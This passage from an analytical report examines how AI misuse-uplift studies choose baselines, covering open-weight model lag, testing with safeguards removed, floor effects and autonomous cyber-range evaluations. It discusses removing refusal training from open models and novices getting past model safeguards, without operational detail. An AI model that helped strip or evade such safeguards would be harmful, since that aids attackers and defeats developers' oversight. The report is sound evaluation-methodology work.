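| Releasing M encourages more people to try, so attempts rise to 1.5 a month | (1.5 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.02) × 4 | 0.22 |

The last row matters because an uplift trial would miss this effect. Researchers ask every participant to attempt the task, so they can't observe whether access to a capable model leads people to try something they would otherwise have considered hopeless.

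The formula also assumes that attackers don't wait. An attacker who expects an equally good model in four months might postpone all four attempts until then, when each would have a 5% chance of success. He would average 0.2 successes whether or not the developer released M, so withholding M would only delay the attempts. The delay could still be valuable because it would give defenders time to fix weaknesses, and the attacker might give up.

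Releasing M can also improve the alternatives. Competitors may train their own models on M's answers, a technique called distillation, and so catch up sooner than if M had stayed private. M's release then also raises $p_B$, and comparing M with today's alternatives misses that part of its effect.

Finally, the formula counts every success equally, regardless of how much damage it does. An average of 0.12 extra successes might be tolerable for a minor computer intrusion but unacceptable for a pandemic.

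### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the obvious candidates for an attacker's best alternative, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model by four months on average. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them, which favored open models. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher raised the estimated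 lag to six months.

The average gap in capability was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons why it may have underestimated the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers concentrate more on public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models. The second reason matters for an uplift study of an unreleased model, which may be further ahead of open models than anything on the index.

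The UK institute's estimate covers only cyber capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in long attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

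AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, and a model that gets stuck may either not know how to complete that step or be unable to keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other kinds of capability.

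Price may also matter to an attacker. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheapest model, which might partly make up for a lower success rate.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same open model that month and reached similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber capabilities to a model released four months earlier, and in overall capabilities to one released six months earlier. CAISI's results also support Epoch AI's concern about public benchmarks. On a public software engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42% and 78%.

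Newer models haven't clearly narrowed the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest leading models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Its method differs from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has grown.

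These estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open models match, but $T$ is a prediction of how long an open model will take to match M. The two are about equal only if progress is steady. AISI observed unusually large jumps in cyber capability from two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In the invented example, setting $T$ to seven months instead of four raises the extra successes from 0.12 to 0.21.

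A model that matches another on tests may not be equally useful to an attacker. All of these organisations tested models working without people, and a novice might get less out of an open model than its score suggests, for instance because it is harder to set up. None of the estimates is specifically about biology, so anyone who uses a lag of four months in a study of biological weapons has to assume that biology follows a similar pattern.

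### Which version of the model the attacker can reach

The assisted group needs the same scrutiny as the comparison group. An attacker might be able to use M with its safeguards working or with them removed. He might also have no access, if the developer has limited M to approved users. The success rate $p_M$ should be for the version he can use.

With an open-weight model, the version an attacker could use today is usually the one without safeguards. AISI notes that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A novice may not know how to do this, but can use a version that someone else has modified and shared. Kapoor and colleagues describe this happening with sexual images, where non-experts could easily use a model once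 someone had adapted it.

Closed models are more complicated, because safeguards may work on some occasions and fail on others. Suppose an attacker gets M's full help on a fraction $q$ of his attempts and falls back on his best alternative for the rest. If $p_{\text{off}}$ is the success rate with M's safeguards off, then:

$$\text{extra successes} = a \times q \times (p_{\text{off}} - p_B) \times T$$

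If $p_{\text{off}}$ is 5% and the safeguards fail on one attempt in five, the invented example gives $1 \times 0.2 \times 0.03 \times 4 = 0.024$ extra successes. With the safeguards off, $q$ is 1 and the answer is 0.12 again. If the developer keeps attackers away from M, $q$ and the answer are both 0. The formula overestimates the extra successes if the developer catches attackers who test its safeguards, and underestimates them if M gives useful help with harmless-looking parts of the task even when its safeguards are working.

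Testers nevertheless often switch safeguards off. In its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have these safeguards on. CAISI left the models' refusal training in place, and it used the public configuration when it tested the safeguards themselves.

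Testing a model without safeguards shows the developer what could happen if the safeguards failed, and therefore how strong they need to be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that testing only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody later found a way around them. The standard therefore asks developers to report which safeguards were on during testing.

But the result is an upper estimate with respect to safeguards, because it assumes they provide no protection. In the example, a developer who mistook it for the uplift from the released product would overestimate the extra successes by a factor of five. Actual uplift could still be higher than the result, because real attackers may be more persistent than the participants, and people may discover better ways to use the model after the trial ends.

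The comparison group should also get the version of the alternative that an attacker could use. If researchers turn M's safeguards off but give the comparison group a closed model that refuses to help, part of the measured difference will come from the refusals. An open-weight model would be a better comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, which had their public safeguards on. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily GLM-5.2 answers more than how capable it is.

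A weaker open model could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one that blocks his requests. In that case, the closed model's release adds little risk while its safeguards hold, even if its capabilities are six months ahead. AISI is concerned that after those six months, the same capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

### Nobody observes the attacker's alternatives

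The present-day baseline depends on a claim about what attackers would do without M, and there is very little evidence for any such claim. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software vulnerabilities. They had seen advertisements for such tools on the dark web, but couldn't tell whether the tools relied on open models. Attackers may not know which model is best, may lack the equipment to run it, or may not think of using AI at all. Researchers can't recruit real attackers to ask them what they would do.

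One reply is to define the baseline by what is available to attackers, whether or not they use it. Researchers can check what is available by obtaining the same models and testing them. But assuming that attackers choose the best alternative isn't cautious, because it makes $p_B$ as high as possible and so makes M's marginal risk as low as possible. An amateur who uses only products he has heard of might gain a lot from a famous new chatbot, even if a better-informed attacker who already has a good open model would gain almost nothing.

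Researchers could also let the comparison group use anything publicly available except M, and record what people choose. This would show which tools people with a given level of skill find and how well they use them. But their choices may differ from an attacker's, because an attacker has a reason to avoid companies that monitor their users and a paid volunteer doesn't.

A more modest approach is to run the calculation with several plausible alternatives. In the invented example, M causes 0.12 extra successes if attackers would otherwise use the older model and 0.16 if they would use only a search engine. If the developer would make the same decision with either figure, it doesn't need to know which is right. Otherwise, it has to decide which kind of attacker worries it most. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested choosing a comparison by looking to scientific consensus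 or consulting the people who will use the results.

When the purpose is to decide whether to release M, an internet-only baseline also requires an assumption about what attackers would do without M. It assumes they would use no AI. That may be true of some amateurs, but it is hard to defend for an attacker who was willing to use M.

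## Comparing with a fixed date before capable AI

With a fixed-date baseline, researchers choose a past year and measure how much better people do with the new model than people did with the tools of that year. They don't have to guess what attackers would use instead of the new model, and the baseline doesn't change when a rival developer releases a model.

The main argument for this approach is that society decided how much risk to accept before capable AI existed. Laboratory inspections, checks on orders of dangerous materials and police budgets took shape when few people could carry out an attack. Suppose ten people a year try, and 1% succeed with the tools available at the fixed date. The defences then face one success every ten years on average. If AI raises the success rate to 5%, they face one every two years. The defences have to cope with the total increase from all AI releases,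 even if a developer is right that its latest model added almost nothing.

People never explicitly agreed to the earlier level of risk, though, and may have tolerated it only because they hadn't noticed it or could do little about it. The choice of year is therefore partly a value judgement.

### How small steps add up

Suppose novices complete a task 10% of the time with the tools of the named year, and a developer adds protections if a model raises the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. Five models come out one after another, each raising the success rate by another 3 points, and nothing else changes.

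| Release | Successes per 100 | Added since the previous release | Added since the named year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 22 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 15 |

Measured from the named year, the second release crosses the threshold. Measured from the previous release, none of them does, although together they add 15 points. If $p_0$ is the success rate in the named year and $p_k$ the rate with release $k$, then

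$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_5 - p_4) = p_5 - p_0$$

Evaluators who use the latest model as the baseline check each term on the left but never the sum. In this example, they could keep reporting a gain of 3 points until the thirtieth release, when everybody would succeed.

Using ratios makes this worse, because the first release multiplies the success rate by 1.3 and the fifth by only 1.14, although both add 3 points. The timing of releases also matters, because a single model that added all 15 points would have triggered the protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now deploy better models more often than ever, which makes small steps more likely.

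One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large change in absolute capability. Paskov and colleagues also warn against keeping a baseline so old that it no longer describes realistic conditions.

Developers' earlier releases help set the baseline for their later models. If one company made all five models, attackers can succeed 22% of the time without the fifth only because the company released the fourth. Unless it has published the fourth model's weights, a company that runs the model on its own servers could still withdraw it, so a comparison with the third model is feasible too. If five different companies made the models, each can truthfully claim to have added 3 points, and no single company's decision accounts for the total of 15. A regulator setting rules for all five companies would have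 good reason to look at that total.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) includes a comparison with a moving baseline. OpenAI's researchers trained an open-weight model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. On biological risk, it scored within noise of the best existing open-weight models or marginally above them. On that evidence its release added little, but the same could be true of each later model compared with the one before it. To guard against this, the paper also offers a comparison with o3, an OpenAI model that had not reached the "High" level in the company's framework, which for biology is defined relative to a fixed year. The open-weight model scored below o3. These tests did not involve human users, so they provide less evidence of what a novice could do.

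### The years that developers have named

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the "baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model. It gives no number for "meaningful", so the 5-point threshold used here is only an illustration.

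Other parts of the framework use other reference points. For AI that speeds up AI research, the High level refers to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. For cyberattacks, it refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", with no year. OpenAI tracks a risk only if nobody can currently cause the harm with "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI. This wording does not distinguish today's tools without AI from the tools of 2021. In the invented figures from earlier sections, there were 20 successes per 100 with today's tools without AI and 15 per 100 with the tools of 2019.

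The comparison with 2021 determines only whether OpenAI counts a model as High. The committee that judges the safeguards also considers the risk from other companies' models, so a present-day comparison can influence what OpenAI does about a model it has classified as High.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice, repeats the 2021 wording for the second of three risk tiers. The first tier is for models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", without naming a year. One model can fit both descriptions. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 24% with today's search engines and their AI-written answers, and 25% with the model. The model is barely better than today's search engines but far better than the 2021 tools. OpenAI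 would presumably apply the higher tier.

The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The events behind the announcement concerned cyber capabilities, so they are no particular reason to expect a different comparison year for biology.

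Anthropic has used a later date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* attributes the phrase "2023 level online resources", quoted earlier, to a 2025 Anthropic publication. Researchers who use this date also have to exclude chatbots, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both available to the public in 2023.

Two developers who use the same threshold but different baseline years apply different standards. If ordinary progress raised novices' success rate by 3 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, a model that brings the rate to 6 points above the 2021 baseline brings it to only 3 points above the 2023 baseline. The model crosses a 5-point threshold for the developer using 2021 but not for the one using 2023. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also notes that thresholds often don't specify whether the people in the comparison have AI.

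A company can also change a date written into its policy whenever it revises the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than three years after version 1.0. Outsiders would have to check each revision to see whether the date had changed.

### What it would take to bring the year back

Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control, which is a comparison group within a study, from a baseline, which is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. A past year can be a baseline without being recreated if somebody measured performance at the time. One of OpenAI's definitions of its highest level for AI self-improvement uses 2024 as a baseline. A model reaches that level if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps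 this up for several months. OpenAI needs no comparison group for this because it knows when it built its own models.

Hardly anyone timed novices at laboratory tasks in 2021, so researchers have to assemble a group today that resembles people from that year. This means undoing every relevant change since then.

Chatbots are the easiest AI tools to exclude because researchers can block them on supervised computers, though participants may still use one in the evening. Researchers can also deal with search engines that put AI-written answers above the links. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests barring the comparison group from certain search engines or websites. If the comparison group still sees these answers, it gets some help from AI, and the estimated uplift is too low.

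AI-written web pages are harder to remove, because many carry no label. Researchers could restrict participants to copies of pages saved before a certain date. But an archive lacks the search engine of its day, and participants can't get replies to new questions on an archived forum. They would probably do worse than people working at that date, which would make the uplift look too high. Leaving the AI-written pages in place could bias the estimate either way, because some explain things well and others are wrong or waste time.

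Researchers can't remove what participants have learned from chatbots, or restore the search and reading habits they have lost. They could recruit people who have never used a chatbot, but such people are becoming rare. The assisted group would have to come from the same pool, and its members might get little out of the model because they don't know how to use it.

Equipment, software and instructional videos have improved too, and some have become cheaper. In a laboratory study, the researchers supply the equipment, so they could provide older models and a budget that buys only what it would have bought in the named year. Price belongs in the comparison, at least for OpenAI, because the company considers whether an attacker could already cause the harm for the same cost when it decides which risks to track.

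The assisted group also uses tools, which raises a further difficulty. In the earlier invented figures, people with model M outperform people in the past year by 15 points, of which better tools account for 5 and M for 10. The study measures all 15 points if the assisted group has today's tools, but only 10 if it has the old ones. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which other tools the novice has, so either reading is possible. The figures also assume that M doesn't make the new tools more useful. If it did, the gap between the two results would include that effect as well.

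The table below uses the first reading, in which the assisted group has today's tools.

| Change since the named year | Can researchers undo it? | Effect on the estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Yes, during supervised sessions | Too low |
| AI answers in search results | Mostly, by restricting search engines | Too low |
| AI-written web pages | Only with an archive, which has side effects | Too low if the pages help, too high if they mislead |
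| Knowledge gained from chatbots | No | Too low |
| Lost habits of searching and reading | No, although practice beforehand might help | Too high |
| Better equipment, software and videos | Partly | Too low |
| Lower prices | Mostly, by setting a budget | Too low |

An internet-only group with chatbots and AI search answers blocked is a fairly good approximation of a present-day person who goes without AI for a few hours or days. It approximates 2021 poorly because participants still have most of what has changed since then. It also doesn't represent a present-day world without AI. Elster required a counterfactual world to branch off from some point in real history, and blocking websites for 100 participants doesn't supply that point.

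### Whether a biased approximation is good enough

Defenders of the fixed date can reply that a safety rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a model is on, not the exact uplift. If the internet-only group does better than people did in the named year, the measured uplift is too low, so a result above the threshold means the true figure is above it too.

Let $b$ be the success rate of today's internet-only group minus the success rate in the named year. Then

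$$\text{uplift since the named year} = \text{measured uplift} + b$$

Suppose experts think better tools and lower prices have raised the comparison group's success rate by 1 to 4 points. They put the effect of AI-written pages between −1 and +2 points, and the effect of changed skills and habits between −3 and +3 points. If all the extremes could occur together, $b$ is between −3 and +9 points.

A measured uplift of 10 points then means an uplift since the named year of between 7 and 19 points, which is clearly above a 5-point threshold. A measured uplift of 2 points means anything from −1 to 11, which could be above or below the threshold. To show that the model was below the threshold, the assisted group would have to do more than 4 points worse than the group without AI. These ranges don't include sampling error, which was about 12 points either way in the earlier example with 100 people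 in each group.

So a study with an internet-only group can show that a model has crossed a fixed-date threshold, but it can hardly show that a model hasn't. Even showing that a model has crossed it depends on how negative $b$ could be, which depends mostly on whether people have become worse at working without AI. If the task is an hour of following printed instructions, lost research habits probably matter little and better tools would have the larger effect. If it takes weeks of finding information and correcting one's own mistakes, the sign of $b$ is much less certain.

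OpenAI has sometimes dealt with this uncertainty by treating a model as though it had reached a new threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under that rule, measured uplifts of 2 and 10 points would lead to the same protections. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that a trial can change the decision only by ruling the uplift out, and the approximation does that badly. A fixed year can therefore still be useful in a developer's policy even if an uplift trial contributes little to applying it.

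The range for $b$ will also tend to widen as the named year gets further in the past. A developer could adopt a more recent year to keep the comparison reproducible, but the comparison would then leave out any increase before that year. If the developer in the first example moved its baseline to the date of the fifth release, the measured increase would drop from 15 points to zero, and later increases would be measured from that higher level.

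Keeping the old year also has a drawback. Once one model has crossed the threshold, every better successor will cross it too, so the comparison can't distinguish a successor that adds 1 point from one that adds 20. OpenAI's next biological level, Critical, depends on whether a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, rather than on a comparison with a past year.

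### Adding up the differences between models

Researchers can also track accumulated risk by adding up the differences found in a series of trials. The first trial compares the first model with no AI, the next compares the second model with the first, and so on. Most of these comparisons are feasible because researchers can assign participants to either of two existing models. Only the first trial requires a group without AI, and somebody may have run it years ago, when such a group was easier to form.

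The sum equals the total uplift only if each model has the same success rate in both trials in which it appears. The first model, for example, must do as well in the second trial, where it is the old model, as it did in the first, where it was the new one. Both trials therefore need the same task, scoring and kind of participants. The old model must also remain available unchanged, which a company running it on its own servers may not guarantee. This is easier with open-weight models, because researchers can keep a copy.

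Changes in people's skills are a bigger problem. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected even the same participants to perform differently after six months, because they would be more familiar with AI. Suppose that in the first trial 10% succeed without AI and 13% with the first model. By the second trial, people have become better at using chatbots, so 15% succeed with the first model and 18% with the second. Chaining gives $3 + 3 = 6$ points, but the success rate has risen by 8, because users gained 2 points with the first model between the trials. Chaining would therefore tend to understate the accumulated risk if people keep getting better at using the same models.

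A task that 10% of novices complete without AI may also become too easy after several model releases, and the differences between models then shrink because nearly everybody succeeds. Switching to a harder task avoids this but breaks the chain of comparisons, because 3 points on the new task aren't equivalent to 3 points on the old one.

Chaining also requires many more participants. In the example with five releases, a single trial with 100 people in each group could compare the fifth model directly with the tools of the named year, and would estimate the 15-point difference to within about 10 points either way. Five separate trials of the same size would use 1,000 people instead of 200, and their combined estimate would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The chain would need roughly 5,100 participants to match the precision of the single trial. Paskov and colleagues'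 interviewees already found it hard to repeat a study for a new model, because each repetition requires recruiting new people.

A better version would include the same old open-weight model as a comparison in every trial. Researchers could measure each new model directly against this anchor, which would show the total of many small improvements without accumulating errors from trial to trial. If the anchor's success rate on the same task rose over time, researchers would also know that the participants or their other tools had changed. Researchers can still give participants a model downloaded in 2024, but they can't recreate the conditions of 2021. They would therefore still have to estimate the anchor's uplift over 2021 from old records or expert judgement.

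## Measuring the AI system without an unaided group

An internet-only group is a poor match both for an attacker who can use today's tools and for one limited to the tools of 2021. Researchers could drop the comparison group instead of looking for a better one, and measure only how well the AI system performs, or how well people perform with it.

### When the subtraction adds little

If people without AI almost never succeed, the uplift is nearly equal to the success rate with AI. When researchers already know that unaided novices fail, testing another 76 of them adds very little information, and it would be more useful to give those 76 the AI system too. If about 10% of assisted participants succeed, a trial with 77 of them estimates that rate to within about 7 percentage points, and a trial with 153 estimates it to within about 5.

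The argument for leaving out an unaided group is stronger when the system does the task itself. If someone types one instruction and the system then works alone for several hours, the result depends mostly on the system and little on who typed the instruction. Without AI, the same person would be attempting by hand a job that she doesn't do at all with AI, so comparing the two would mainly confirm that she can't do it. A developer would rather know how reliable the system is, where it fails, and whether the next version is better.

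If researchers drop the unaided group because unaided people nearly always fail, they can still recruit an assisted group, whose results will reflect the mistakes users make. Only the second argument, that the system does the work itself, supports testing the system without people.

Both arguments assume that unaided people rarely succeed. This assumption needs to be checked for each task and each kind of attacker, and it is least plausible for attackers who are already skilled.

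### What zero successes can show

Suppose 8 of 77 people (10.4%) complete a task with an AI system, and none of 76 people complete it without one. This is a floor effect. The unaided group can't do any worse, so its score no longer measures how hard the task is for its members. The risk ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. If a few unaided people had succeeded by luck, the ratio would have depended heavily on how many did.

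| Successes among 76 people without AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | 10.4 points |
| 1 | 7.9 | 9.1 points |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.8 points |
| 3 | 2.6 | 6.4 points |

Zero successes do limit how high the true rate could be. If each unaided person has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that all 76 fail is $(1-p)^{76}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

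$$(1-p)^{76} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{76} \approx 3.9\%$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about 3 divided by the number of people. At that bound, the risk ratio is $(8/77)/(3/76)$, or roughly 2.6.

This figure is rough because 3.9% is the highest plausible rate for the unaided group, not an estimate of it. The ratio would be about 10 if the true rate were 1%, and over 1,000 if it were 1 in 10,000. The calculation also treats 10.4% as exact, although 8 successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 19%.

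A better calculation allows for uncertainty in both groups. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by $R$. Since the groups are almost the same size and successes are fairly rare, each success has a chance of about $R/(R+1)$ of being in the assisted group. The chance that all eight successes are in that group is $(R/(R+1))^8$, which falls to 2.5% when $R$ is about 1.7. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio therefore starts at about 1.7 and has no upper limit. A developer that adds protections when a model doubles the success rate couldn't be sure that this model did.

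Researchers sometimes add half a success and half a failure to each group to avoid dividing by zero. Here that gives a ratio of about 17. Adding a tenth instead gives about 80, so the ratio depends mostly on the number added.

The trial is still informative. If AI made no difference, the chance that all eight successes would be in the assisted group is about 1 in 300. The risk difference also varies only from 6.4 to 10.4 points for any unaided rate up to the bound, before allowing for sampling error in the assisted group. A floor effect is therefore a much bigger problem for a policy based on ratios than for one based on differences.

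### Novices with models, and models without novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published comparison on computer-based biology tasks. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, included an unaided group, and also tested models alone. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, an American AI company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

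Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but what participants learn from a model may carry over to tasks without it and make the uplift look smaller. Most of the written results also depend on how ten particular people worked.

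The time limit was 90 minutes per question on four of the sets, four to six hours on three others, and 13 hours for a virology design task. People without AI could use the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. People with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use Claude Opus 4 once it came out midway through the study, and request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports.

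Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the abstract describes assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. This roughly matches the adjusted rates that Zhang and colleagues report, about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

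The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments went wrong, shows how unstable ratios can be in real data. Unaided novices scored 5.1% and assisted novices 27.7%, a ratio of 5.4. The novices answered 60 of the test's questions, with two participants on each, so 5.1% probably represents about three correct answers. If the unaided novices had given two correct answers, the ratio would have been about 8, and with five it would have been about 3.

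Both groups scored zero on one of the coding tasks, so the trial couldn't measure uplift on that task. Testing a model on its own can reveal progress on such a task before it shows up in people's results. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed strongly on all three coding tasks from the same benchmark when SecureBio tested it in April 2026.

The exception among the eight sets was the long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they had dropped the unaided group, a novice score of 53.4% on an expert-level task would have looked like alarming evidence of uplift, especially if researchers had guessed that unaided novices would score close to zero.

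Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, but not always.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

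Comparing the novices with the best model holds them to a strict standard, because they couldn't know in advance which model would be best. About half of them expressed doubt about which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some novices rejected correct answers from the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices may have benefited from having hours to work and access to several models and the web, whereas the models answered a single prompt. A few participants also found some of the exam's questions online.

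The safeguards on the models apparently did little to stop the novices. The paper reports that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from an AI system that searched participants' notes for complaints, so it counts people who didn't mention a problem. The same analysis flagged model refusals in the notes of 22% of participants in the condition without AI, so its labels may not be very reliable.

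Refusals also complicate tests of models alone. On the long virology task, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. That approximates the result for a user who accepts the refusal. SecureBio also reports scores for only the questions a model answered, which is closer to what a user who could remove the safeguards might get. The two methods can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but outscored the pre-release GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, though those may not have been typical of the whole test.

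### Three virology scores that don't compare like with like

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports three scores on the Virology Capabilities Test: 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The first two match the study's figures of 22.2% and 27.7%. It is not safe to conclude from the three scores that AI lifts novices above experts, or that the novices then lower the AI's score by about 30 points, though together the scores seem to imply both.

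The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. The experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues, so more time might have helped them considerably. The experts also answered only portions of the 322 questions, and the novices worked on 60. If one group's questions were easier, part of the difference between 22% and 28% is unrelated to AI.

The novices also used older models, from 2025, whereas the scores of 55% to 61% come from 2026 models. Much of the gap between the novices' scores and the models' may therefore reflect a year of technical progress. A fair test would test one model on the same questions, first alone and then with novices using it.

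Even the range of 55% to 61% is hard to reconcile with other results. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full set of questions in April 2026, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. The higher figures may come from later models, other testers, or only the questions without images. The evidence that models outscore individual experts on this test is much clearer, since GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken it. Only the comparison between 5.1% and 27.7% isolates the effect of AI on novices.

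### A fixed standard

Researchers can also do without an unaided group by defining a task and testing whether the AI system can complete it. The UK institute (AISI) did this with a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

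These results estimate how likely a system is to complete the attack when someone tells it to and gives it network access and a certain amount of computation. They don't estimate a change in anyone's performance. The estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours indicates how difficult the attack is, but it doesn't provide a comparison group.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The floor effect applies to models too, since a model that fails all ten times could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

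Counting completed steps shows progress in failed attempts that the completion rate would miss. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 without ever finishing. But the steps aren't equally valuable to an attacker, who may gain nothing from the first 31 if he needs the last one to get what he wants.

Results measured against a fixed standard also depend on the test conditions, so a statement that a model "can carry out a network attack" is incomplete without a description of the network. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, and expected a larger budget to improve the results. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that on other simulated networks, the attacking models' success fell from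 between 41% and 100% to between 0% and 55% when researchers added AI agents as defenders.

A standard eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. When every attempt succeeds, the results can't show further improvement, just as they can't show how hard a task is when every attempt fails.

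### A human expert as the comparison

Researchers can also compare the AI system with someone who is good at the task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this for persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, or to a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic.

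Ordinary online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points relative to the neutral chat. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, raised it by 8.3. The AI models outperformed the ordinary workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6.

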